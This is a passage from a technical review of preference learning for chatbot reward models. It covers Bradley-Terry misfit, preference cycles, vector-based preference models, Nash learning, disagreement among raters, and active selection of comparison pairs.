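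If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives A a score of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. It predicts 47% for A over B, 73% for A over C and 75% for B over C. Each prediction is off by 13 percentage points. As a result, the model slightly favours B over A, even though A won most of their comparisons.

Collecting more labels on the same mix of pairs would not correct the order, but changing the mix could. If raters judged A against B 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, the model would rank A first. Pukdee and colleagues proved in general that the selection of pairs changes the scores when no single scale fits.

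Leaving one of the pairs unlabelled hides the problem. The table gives the scores from labelling only two of the three pairs, with C fixed at 0.

| Pairs labelled | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0 | A, B, C |
| A–C and B–C | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 | B, A, C |
| A–B and A–C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | A, then B and C level |

Each set of scores reproduces its labels perfectly, so a developer who saw a single dataset would have no reason to doubt its scale, although only one of the scales gives the right order.

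### Why ordinary preference data cannot settle the question

Singh and Davidov's test adds up the squared differences between the observed results and the ones that the scores imply. They prove that this total is always zero when the comparisons contain no loop, because the scores can then match every result exactly, whatever people's preferences are. Their proof covers comparisons that produce a number, and they only sketch a version for the Bradley-Terry model. Xing's loop condition leads to the same conclusion for that model, because comparisons without a loop cannot violate it.

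Datasets such as HH-RLHF have one pair of answers per prompt, so the comparisons form no loops. A reward model may still fit such data badly, since one network has to score every answer. But a poor fit could come from the network's limited features as easily as from the raters' preferences.

With a third answer to each prompt, the comparisons form a loop, but one label per pair is still too few to distinguish a real cycle from chance. Suppose three answers are equally good and a rater who must choose flips a coin each time. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such prompts would appear to have cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues raise the same concern about Tversky's forced choices, since some of the gambles were so similar that participants may have been indifferent.

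The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far preferences are from transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who prefers the larger of any two integers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the exception is that they prefer 0 over 2, their preferences contain one cycle. If it is that they prefer 0 over 101, there are 100 cycles, although reversing that one preference would remove them all.

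Tests that use the size of the discrepancies work much better. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and a discrepancy in just two groups of three items. Kendall and Smith's 1940 method of counting cycles detected the misfit in 8% of simulations, while Singh and Davidov's test detected it in 82%.

In a test on chatbot answers, if the splits are close to even and each of three pairs receives n independent labels, the loop total has a standard error of about 3.5/√n. A total as large as the professor's would reach two standard errors with about a dozen labels per pair, but a misfit as small as the one in Arena would need roughly 700, all on answers to a single prompt. Researchers could pool evidence from many prompts only if the discrepancies had some pattern in common.

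A sample may be too small to reveal a misfit, so failing to find one is not evidence that preferences are transitive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) therefore reverses the usual test. Its null hypothesis is that weak stochastic transitivity fails, and rejecting that hypothesis confirms the condition. With three items and an observed 60 to 40 split in favour of the higher-ranked item in every pair, confirmation at the 5% level takes about 105 judgments per pair. The threshold for the test statistic stays the same for any number of items, but every pair must receive the same number of judgments.

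An experiment to find out whether individual raters have cyclic preferences would have to show the same people all three pairings of three answers repeatedly, with enough other material in between that they don't just remember their earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten people judge the same pairs twice, but with only two answers to each question. Repetition is also harder with chatbot answers than with gambles, because a rater who has already read a long answer twice may skim it the third time.

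Cycles are easier to study in language models that act as judges, but the results are evidence about the models, not people. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two older models compare answers from groups of three chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of the instructions, depending on the group. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that guessing would produce. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 chatbots contained no cycles when averaged over all instructions and both orders of presentation. Chawla and colleagues had seven newer models choose repeatedly between items in four tasks, including judging which of two American cities has more people. The violations of strong transitivity were too large for any single ranking with independent noise to explain, even with the wording and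 order of the question held fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better.

### Replacing the score with a vector

Some researchers have abandoned the single score. A network that takes both answers as input can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing K answers takes on the order of K² runs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "general preference model" that needs only one run per answer. The network outputs a vector for each answer, and a fixed formula converts any two vectors into the log-odds that one answer is preferred to the other.

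In the simplest version, each vector has two coordinates and a length of 1, so it is an arrow pointing to a position on a circle. The log-odds of answer i over answer j are

log-odds = λ sin(θ_j − θ_i)

where θ is the direction of an answer's arrow and λ is a strength that depends on the prompt. An answer beats every answer whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three arrows at 0°, 120° and 240° therefore form a cycle. With λ set to 1, each answer beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time.

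The general formula allows vectors of any length and includes the Bradley-Terry model as a special case. If all answers have the same second coordinate, the log-odds for a pair depend only on the difference between their first coordinates, which then serve as scores. With enough coordinates, the vectors can represent any table of pairwise log-odds.

Arrows on a circle cannot represent a fourth answer that beats all three members of a cycle, a case that Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. The arrows for those three would have to lie within half a turn of the fourth, but three arrows that form a cycle never fit into half a circle. Vectors with more coordinates can represent this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed number of coordinates is enough for every cycle.

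Their solution is to add an ordinary score back in:

log-odds = (r_i − r_j) + cyclic part

The cyclic part comes from vectors, as in the general preference model, and is bounded. Suppose it lies between −1 and 1. If the fourth answer has a score of 3 and the other three have scores of 0, the fourth beats each of them with log-odds of at least 2, or at least 88% of the time, while the other three keep their cycle.

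The two parts separate exactly only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of (0.13, −0.51), and they acknowledge that the vectors may therefore have captured some of the overall ranking too.

### Cycles that researchers constructed

Both groups tested their models on cycles they had constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ratings for four answers to each prompt on several qualities. One of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, for example, combines honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. These tests show that the models can represent a cycle, but not that raters' choices contain any.

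Zhang and colleagues' model predicted 100% of the preferences in each of four such datasets, although the test prompts also appeared in training, with different pairs of answers. A Bradley-Terry model scored between 50% and 63%. The highest score it could get on a cycle of three is 67%, because a ranking can get at most two of the three pairs right. It came close to that limit on three of the four datasets, though Zhang and colleagues liken its performance to random guessing.

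Huang and colleagues added a fourth answer that beats the other three. Their model learned to identify the best answer sooner than a general preference model with four coordinates, and ended up more accurate. A general preference model with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle.

On RewardBench, which consists of real answers, the general preference model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These are the best results from four vector sizes. Huang and colleagues later compared the models on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark where most tasks involve picking the best of four answers. The table gives the best version of each model.

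| Model | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Score plus cyclic part | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The large advantage with the Gemma model almost disappears here, and the combined model's gains are small. When the researchers removed one constraint from a larger Llama version of the combined model, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.3%, higher than any result for the full model. Differences of less than a percentage point therefore may not mean much.

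Huang and colleagues highlight the questions with several equally good answers, where the combined model scored 74.5% and Bradley-Terry 73.5%. But every score in that category is a multiple of 1/102, so the difference is one question.

It is also unclear why representing cycles should help on these benchmarks. Each question has designated correct answers, so one score per answer would in principle be enough to get everything right. The gains may instead come from the vectors' extra flexibility during training.

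### Training a chatbot without a best answer

When preferences form a cycle, a chatbot cannot simply learn to give the best answer, because there isn't one. A chatbot that always gives A loses to one that always gives C. Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues introduced for language models, instead looks for the chatbot whose win rate against its toughest possible rival is as high as possible:

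max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Here π is the chatbot in training and π′ is any rival. The solution is what game theory calls a Nash equilibrium. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, and this mix wins half of its comparisons against any rival. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 80% of the time, the solution is to give A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%.

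If one answer beats all the others, Nash learning always chooses it, even if no single scale fits the preferences. In Xing's example, A beats both B and C, so Nash learning would choose A, whereas the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. This requires a preference model that correctly predicts that A beats B, and therefore enough labels on that pair or similar ones.

Developers approximate the solution by self-play. The current chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, a preference model estimates how often each would beat the others, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the answers that win often. This repeats with the updated chatbot.

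Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots by self-play, some with the general preference model and some with a Bradley-Terry model. They evaluated the chatbots on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo. The general preference model led to a higher win rate than Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons, but to a lower one in 10 of the 12 after correction for answer length. In one comparison, switching from Bradley-Terry to the general preference model raised the plain win rate from 42.1% to 45.6%, lowered the corrected rate from 40.0% to 36.1%, and made the answers 17% longer.

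A 9-billion-parameter chatbot trained with Huang and colleagues' combined model reached a corrected win rate of 52.2%, compared with 48.8% with Bradley-Terry and 38.4% before training. The comparison changed the training method as well as the preference model. The new method brings in the cyclic part gradually. With the standard setting, the score has a weight of 2 and the cyclic part a weight of 0 in the first round, and by the third round the weights are 1.58 and 0.42. A chatbot trained for three rounds has therefore learned mostly from the single score.

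## Many raters, one scale

Thurstone's surveys replaced one person's repeated judgments with single judgments from many people, as Case II allows, and preference datasets do the same. This is harmless if people differ from one another in the way that one person's impressions differ from moment to moment. Suppose each rater values an answer at the crowd's average plus a personal deviation, and the deviations follow the same bell curve for every answer and are unrelated between answers. The share of raters who choose A over B then follows Case V exactly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that training on enough pooled choices then ranks answers by their average value to the raters, even if the curve the deviations share isn't a bell curve.

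Pooled percentages cannot show whether people differ in this way. If 70% of labels favour A, every rater may choose A 70% of the time, or 70% of raters may always choose A and the rest always B. Two different raters would agree 58% of the time in either case. To tell the cases apart, a developer would have to ask the same person twice. That person would repeat the choice 58% of the time in the first case and always in the second. In the small three-day retest, people repeated only 68% of their choices, so much of the variation lies within individuals.

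### Consistent raters, cyclic majorities

Three raters, each with a fixed ranking, can produce the same cycle as the professor whose ranking changed from day to day. Suppose one ranks A over B over C, one B over C over A, and one C over A over B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although two thirds of the raters agree on each.

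Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair is exactly tied, some set of scores matches every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and in their simulation about 6% of the possible divisions of a population among those rankings produced a cycle.

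The chance of a cycle grows quickly with the number of answers. If three raters rank three answers at random, they produce a cycle one time in 18. Thirty answers contain ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 44%, and for 300 answers it is at least 99.7%. The true figures are higher because the answers also form many overlapping groups. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance approaches certainty exponentially fast for any number of raters that is three or more.

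They extend the result to rankings that are not purely random. Each answer has a weight between two fixed limits. A rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. As the number of answers grows, cycles again become almost certain. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

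That conclusion is too strong for this model of raters. In an unlimited population, the share of raters who rank one answer above another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The population therefore fits a single scale perfectly. Cycles appear because a small panel's majority on a close pair depends on who happens to be on the panel, and because more pairs become close as answers are added within a fixed range of weights. The theorem is a good reason to distrust small panels' majorities, but it is not evidence that large populations have cyclic preferences.

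Disagreement among raters does not have to produce cycles. If each rater has an ideal length for an answer, and likes answers less the further they are from that length in either direction, the majorities never form a cycle. The economist Duncan Black proved this in 1948 for any preferences of that shape.

### What a single score measures

Even without a cycle, a reward model may not rank the majority's favourite first, as in Xing's example of limited attention. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with mixed raters, a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, the share of raters who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally common pairs and a separate score for every answer.

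This is because training stops where the loss is lowest, and at that point each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the answer with the best actual average must have the highest score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces this equality to Zermelo's work on chess ratings.

Suppose that three of five raters rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A.

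| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% | 0 |

A is the first choice of 60% of the raters, so it beats both rivals, but the model ranks B first and predicts that only 42% of raters would choose A over B. B has the better average rank because nobody ranks it last, whereas two raters rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes this as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. That may be what a developer wants from a chatbot with many users, though critics of the Borda count object that it rewards bland options.

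The result also depends on which other answers the raters see. All five raters place C directly below B, as they might if C were a slightly clumsy rewording of B. If they compared only A and B, the model would rank A first, so adding C moves B to the top. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and how many the raters see depends largely on chance in sampling.

Raters can exploit the rule too. If the three who favour A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

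Choices also don't show how much each person cares. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it adds 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the labels go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from choices alone. Numerical scores could, provided 10 points mean the same to everyone.

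### When the majority's favourite comes first

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that reward models work so well despite following the Borda count because developers usually collect only one label per comparison. If every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label, each observed percentage is 0% or 100%, and an answer's average depends only on how many comparisons it won. An answer that won all its comparisons must therefore come first. If the labels fit a complete ranking, the model reproduces that ranking.

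However, the theorem's winner is determined by the recorded labels and may not be the favourite of most raters. In the example above, suppose a different randomly chosen rater labels each pair. A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. A is therefore less likely than B to come first, even though A is the favourite of most raters. If one randomly chosen rater labelled all three pairs, A would come first 60% of the time.

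The theorem also gives each answer its own score. A real reward model shares features across prompts, so if similar disagreements recur on thousands of prompts, it will tend to learn the underlying percentages and therefore B's advantage.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with the majority "largely incidental", a result of tight budgets. For developers who can afford several labels per pair, they suggest training on the majority vote alone. With every pair labelled, the model ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. But this method loses information about the distances between answers, because a majority vote treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference alike.

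### How far raters disagree, and about what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured disagreement in two datasets with several raters per pair. They counted a pair as divergent if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. Divergent pairs made up 39% of MultiPref, where four raters judged each pair, and 24% of HelpSteer2. Raters held significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

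These rates do not show why the raters disagreed. Ignoring ties, four raters who each picked the better answer 88% of the time would split on about 40% of pairs through independent mistakes alone. The researchers therefore read samples of the divergent pairs and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair. The table shows the main causes.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
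| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row clearly involves mistakes, where a rater missed an error or raters disagreed about how serious it was. Most of the others are matters of taste. When a prompt is ambiguous, both raters may be right about different readings of it. Disagreement over moral values is most visible in the rows on refusals, for example when one answer explains how to physically discipline a pet and the other declines to.

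The researchers inferred these causes from the texts without asking the raters, and they agreed only moderately with one another about them. A rater who preferred the longer answer may generally prefer detail or may have wanted it only that day.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models' predictions were about as decisive on divergent pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model, gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 84% when no rater opposed the majority's choice, and 76% when most raters had judged the pair a tie. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority vote made a smaller model's predictions less confident, but did not help it distinguish divergent pairs from those where raters agreed.

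Much of this disagreement can average out when ranking chatbots. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair in MultiPref, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares their judgments. The two groups disagreed substantially on individual pairs but ranked the six chatbots identically. The matching rankings are weak evidence about larger leaderboards, since the same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models 86% of the time. They are even weaker evidence about reward models, which have to score individual answers.

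### Do the labels record stable preferences?

People will defend choices they did not make. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choices. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty people each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After four of the choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify it. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, or at least unreported. One participant chose an account of how the planet Venus became associated with the devil. The participant was then shown the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer the brightest object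 in the night sky after the moon, and praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu argues that the signal entering RLHF is therefore unreliable, but the swap came after the choice, so a normal labelling system would have stored the answer the person actually picked. The experiment shows that people keep poor track of which text they chose, and that their written reasons are weak evidence of why they chose it. It doesn't show that they would choose differently if they saw the same pair again, since someone can choose carefully between two answers to the same question and soon confuse them.

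The 91% also overstates how completely people were fooled. Some participants described their original choice when justifying a swapped answer. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs. Two raters would agree this often if opinion on every pair split about 67 to 33. Part of the disagreement may arise because the original raters judged half of HH-RLHF for harmlessness, while Wu's participants simply picked the better answer.

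Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, look for instability in ratings, drawing on survey research from the 1960s which found that many people answer political questions without a settled opinion. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave scores more than 30 points apart to 16.7% of prompt pairs that the researchers considered equivalent. One person gave 100 to a request for help in disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

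This instability was related to how harmful raters judged prompts to be, so it would not average out over many raters as random instability would. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored harm 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who discards unreliable raters may therefore also change what counts as harmful.

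It is unclear whether the new verdicts are better. Part of the link may be mechanical, because someone who rates everything at 100 looks perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. The data are also ratings of single prompts. A rater who scores everything 13 points lower would still make the same choice between two answers, so that bias does not affect preference labels. Sensitivity to wording still affects them, and could decide a choice between two nearly tied answers.

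### Letting raters differ

The simplest remedy gives each rater a separate level of precision. One such model, described in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), adds a multiplier γ for each rater to Thurstone's Case V:

P(rater chooses A over B) = Φ( γ(S₁ − S₂) )

With a gap of 1, a rater with γ = 1 chooses A 84% of the time, and one with γ = 0.1 chooses A 54% of the time. The second rater's labels are nearly random, so they have little influence on the fitted scores. Reducing a rater's influence this way is useful when the rater is careless but wrong when the rater has different preferences, because the model assumes that everyone has the same underlying order. If a minority consistently prefers short answers, the model can only treat its members as unreliable.

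Distributional rewards, which assign each answer a spread of values, can at least show that an answer is divisive. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested them on HH-RLHF without marking which labels rewarded helpfulness and which rewarded harmlessness. The text of an answer explained 89% of the variation in learned value when they trained on only the helpfulness labels and 77% on only the harmlessness labels, but 53% on the mixture, which showed that something missing from the model's input was affecting the labels.

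They then used the spread to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. For two distributional models, the figures were 30.5% and 32.1% when the researchers ranked answers by the average of each distribution. They fell to 20.3% and 13.4% when the researchers used a pessimistic estimate, the bottom 1% of each distribution. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was about two percentage points below the standard model's. Pessimistic ranking suits safety, but on a question of taste it would penalise any answer that some people love and others dislike.

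Adapting a chatbot to individual users requires knowing what each one prefers. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, extract many rewards from ordinary preference labels. For each label, they subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's. They find the directions along which these differences vary most and treat each direction as a separate reward. A few labels from a new user determine how much weight each reward gets for that user, with no further training of the network.

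With a 2-billion-parameter model, the best of the top 100 directions for humour was 96% accurate, compared with 69% for a single trained score. For user-friendliness, the accuracies were 80% and 51%. Choosing the best direction after seeing the test results inflates its accuracy, but with around 80 test pairs, the best of 100 random guessers would reach only about 65%. Researchers also defined the criteria, and real people may combine them in less tidy ways.

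*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that anonymous pairwise labels cannot reveal what kinds of rater exist. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A over B over C, and the other half rank them C over B over A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if the raters were spread equally over all six possible rankings. Yet these populations are very different, since nobody in the first has B as a favourite and a third of the second do. Asking each rater to rank all three answers would distinguish the two populations.

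Recording who gave each label would also help, because in the first population anyone who chooses A over B also chooses B over C, while in the second only a third do. But according to *Whose Gold?*, datasets that keep each rater's labels are scarce, and HelpSteer2 was published without rater identities.

### Training raters to fit the model

A developer could change how the raters choose instead of changing the model to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, with people who compared short paths of a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle gains points for coins and for reaching its goal, and loses points for each move. Under one model of preference, people choose the path with more points so far. Under another, they choose the path with better decisions, even if the benefits come later.

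Displaying the relevant quantity beside each path moved people's choices significantly towards the model the researchers were targeting. So did teaching people to calculate it, in groups of ten. The lesson carried over to a new game for counting points but not for judging decisions, probably because the second calculation was tiring. Changing only the question had a small effect. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards counting points, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage one model significantly moved people towards another.

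Better conformity did not always produce a better reward function. People trained to count points matched the model much more closely than untrained people did, but the reward functions learned from their labels performed poorly. The researchers attributed this to a limitation of the model, which can leave the true rewards undetermined.

One objection is that the labels may then fit the model without reflecting what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying rewards. That is reasonable in their game, because they had told everyone what each coin and move was worth. Nobody can tell raters the true value of a chatbot's answer in advance, so a developer could not easily tell whether training the raters had clarified their preferences or replaced them.

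How to handle disagreement among raters depends on its cause. If some take "helpful" to mean informative and others comforting, a clearer question removes the misunderstanding. If they understand the question but prefer answers of different lengths, training them all to prefer short answers would make the labels fit a single scale better, but users who like detail would get a chatbot that suits them less.

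## How an informative pair is chosen

A developer who can pay for 50,000 labels may have millions of pairs of answers to choose from. Many selection rules favour near ties, which are pairs whose answers have almost the same estimated score.

### Why a near tie teaches most

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the gap between two answers is slightly wider than the current estimate. If the gap is 0, widening it by 0.1 raises the chance that a rater picks the better answer from 50% to 52.5%. If the gap is 3, raters already pick the better answer 95% of the time, and the same widening adds only 0.4 percentage points. Labels also vary less when the gap is 3, which makes a small shift easier to detect, but this only partly makes up for the shift being smaller.

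Fisher information, which measures how precisely observations determine an unknown quantity, combines the two effects. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one label's information about the gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater chooses the first answer.

| Gap in log-odds | Choice of the better answer | Information in one label | Share of a tie's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
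| 0.67 | 66% | 0.224 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.149 | 60% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 0.070 | 28% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 18% |

A label on a tie is therefore about 5.5 times as informative as one at a gap of 3. After n labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is 1/√(n × information), so a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 labels on the tie and about 550 on the pair with a gap of 3. Ties are also the most informative pairs under Thurstone's Case V, but the ratio for the same two percentages is only about 3. The two models thus differ considerably in how informative they make a label on an obvious choice, even though they predict nearly the same choices.

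The possible gain from seeking out ties depends on how often raters agree. Two independent raters disagree about a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the information in one label, p(1 − p). For HH-RLHF, Wu cites agreement of about 63% between researchers and annotators. With 37% disagreement, the average information per label from random pairs is 0.185, or 74% of the maximum of 0.25. Replacing random pairs with perfect ties would therefore raise the information per label by only about a third. If agreement were 75%, the same replacement would double it. When people often disagree about a dataset, many of its pairs are already close, so any larger gain has to come from something other than closeness.

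### Uncertain outcomes and uncertain scores

A rater's choice can be hard to predict even when there is nothing left to learn from it. If 1,000 raters have split evenly over two answers, the next rater is about equally likely to choose either one, but the developer already knows that the gap is close to zero. If nobody has judged a pair and the gap is equally likely to be 3 in either direction, the next label is just as hard to predict, but it will leave the developer 95% sure which answer is better.

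Expected information gain distinguishes these cases. It is the uncertainty about the next label minus the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew the scores. The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 bits for the second.

D-optimal design applies similar reasoning to many unknown scores at once. Imagine the set of all score values that are plausible given the labels so far. A D-optimal design is the allocation of labels that makes the volume of this set as small as possible. The reduction from one more label grows with

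p(1 − p) × v

where v is the variance of the current estimate of the gap. A known tie with v = 0.1 scores 0.025. A pair with an estimated gap of 3 but v = 2 scores 0.09, so it is the better choice even though its outcome is easier to predict. A related criterion, G-optimal design, minimises the largest v of any pair. Some versions of both criteria leave out p(1 − p) and so ignore closeness altogether.

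### From staircases to rankings

Experimenters in psychophysics were choosing comparisons adaptively long before reward models existed. With a fixed set of weights, many trials test differences that the observer always or never notices. In a staircase procedure, the experimenter makes the difference smaller after two correct replies in a row and larger after any error. The difference settles where the observer has a 50% chance of giving two correct replies in a row, which means a 71% chance of being correct on each trial. Bayesian versions from the 1980s re-estimate the observer's threshold after every reply and set the next difference accordingly. A reward model's developer has to pick from existing answers and estimate the gaps between them, whereas these experimenters could set the difference exactly by adding or removing grams.

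Ranking a fixed list is closer to the developer's problem. If choices contained no noise, a good sorting method could order 100 items with little more than 525 comparisons, out of 4,950 possible pairs. Jamieson and Nowak showed in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) that structure among the items can reduce this number much further. They assumed that each item has a position in a space of d dimensions and that people prefer items closer to some ideal point. Under these assumptions, roughly d log n well-chosen comparisons are enough to recover a typical ranking of n items, while randomly chosen comparisons have to cover almost every pair.

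The Bradley-Terry curve itself saves far fewer comparisons. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and When Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel and colleagues, 2019) uses noisy choices to rank items by each item's chance of beating a random opponent, known as the Borda count, and uses confidence intervals to decide which items need more comparisons. This method does not require a single latent scale, so it works even when preferences are cyclic. As long as no choice is close to certain, assuming a Thurstone or Bradley-Terry model reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. For reward models, this suggests that the savings will come from features that many answers share, much as in Jamieson and Nowak's space, rather than from the shape of the curve.

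Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, used simulations to compare several rules for selecting pairs from a fixed list of items. They kept a probability distribution over every item's score and updated it after each comparison. For each possible pair, their new rules calculate the updated distribution after either result, then average the improvement over the two results, weighted by their probabilities. One rule picks the pair with the largest expected change in the ranking, another the largest expected drop in uncertainty about ranks, and a third the largest expected increase in the spread of the scores relative to their uncertainty.

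Jayasinghe and colleagues designed these rules because the most uncertain pair may be a poor choice. In their example, item E has lost to every item it has met but has never met C. A program that treats C against E as wholly unknown will select that pair, although the other results make the answer fairly obvious. Yet at low to moderate noise, picking the most uncertain pair recovered the ranking best. Looking ahead to the spread of the scores produced a better ranking only at the highest noise levels. Picking the most uncertain pair may have done well because a Bradley-Terry model already infers much about C against E from their results against other opponents.

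Jayasinghe and colleagues also prove that their estimates converge on the true scores under adaptive selection. The proof relies on choosing a pair at random every so often, so that no part of the list is left out indefinitely.

### How adaptive school assessment overstated its reliability

In comparative judgement, teachers compare pieces of student work two at a time instead of marking them, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into scores. The adaptive version pairs pieces whose current scores are similar. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial in which 28 judges used it on 357 design portfolios. They made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The first four rounds matched portfolios with the same number of wins, as a Swiss chess tournament does. Later rounds aimed for a score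 gap of 0.67, at which the judges found the decision manageable and each choice still gives 90% of the information it would give for a pair with equal scores.

The trial reported a reliability of 0.95, where reliability is the share of the variation in the scores that comes from real differences in quality rather than error. The spread of the portfolios was 4.45 times the typical error, which gives a reliability of 4.45² / (1 + 4.45²) = 0.95.

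Such figures turned out to be untrustworthy. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated adaptive sessions and obtained reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data, where there is no real quality to measure.

Adaptive pairing inflates reliability because it exaggerates score differences that arise by chance. A portfolio that wins 15 of 20 comparisons against average opponents gets a score 1.1 above average. If its opponents are rated 1 above average, the same record puts it about 2.1 above average. When all results are random, those opponents' high ratings are also due to luck. But adaptive pairing mostly matches lucky portfolios with each other and unlucky ones with each other, so few comparisons between the two groups remain to show that they are equally good. The scores therefore spread too far apart, and the reliability formula counts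 the extra spread as real differences between portfolios.

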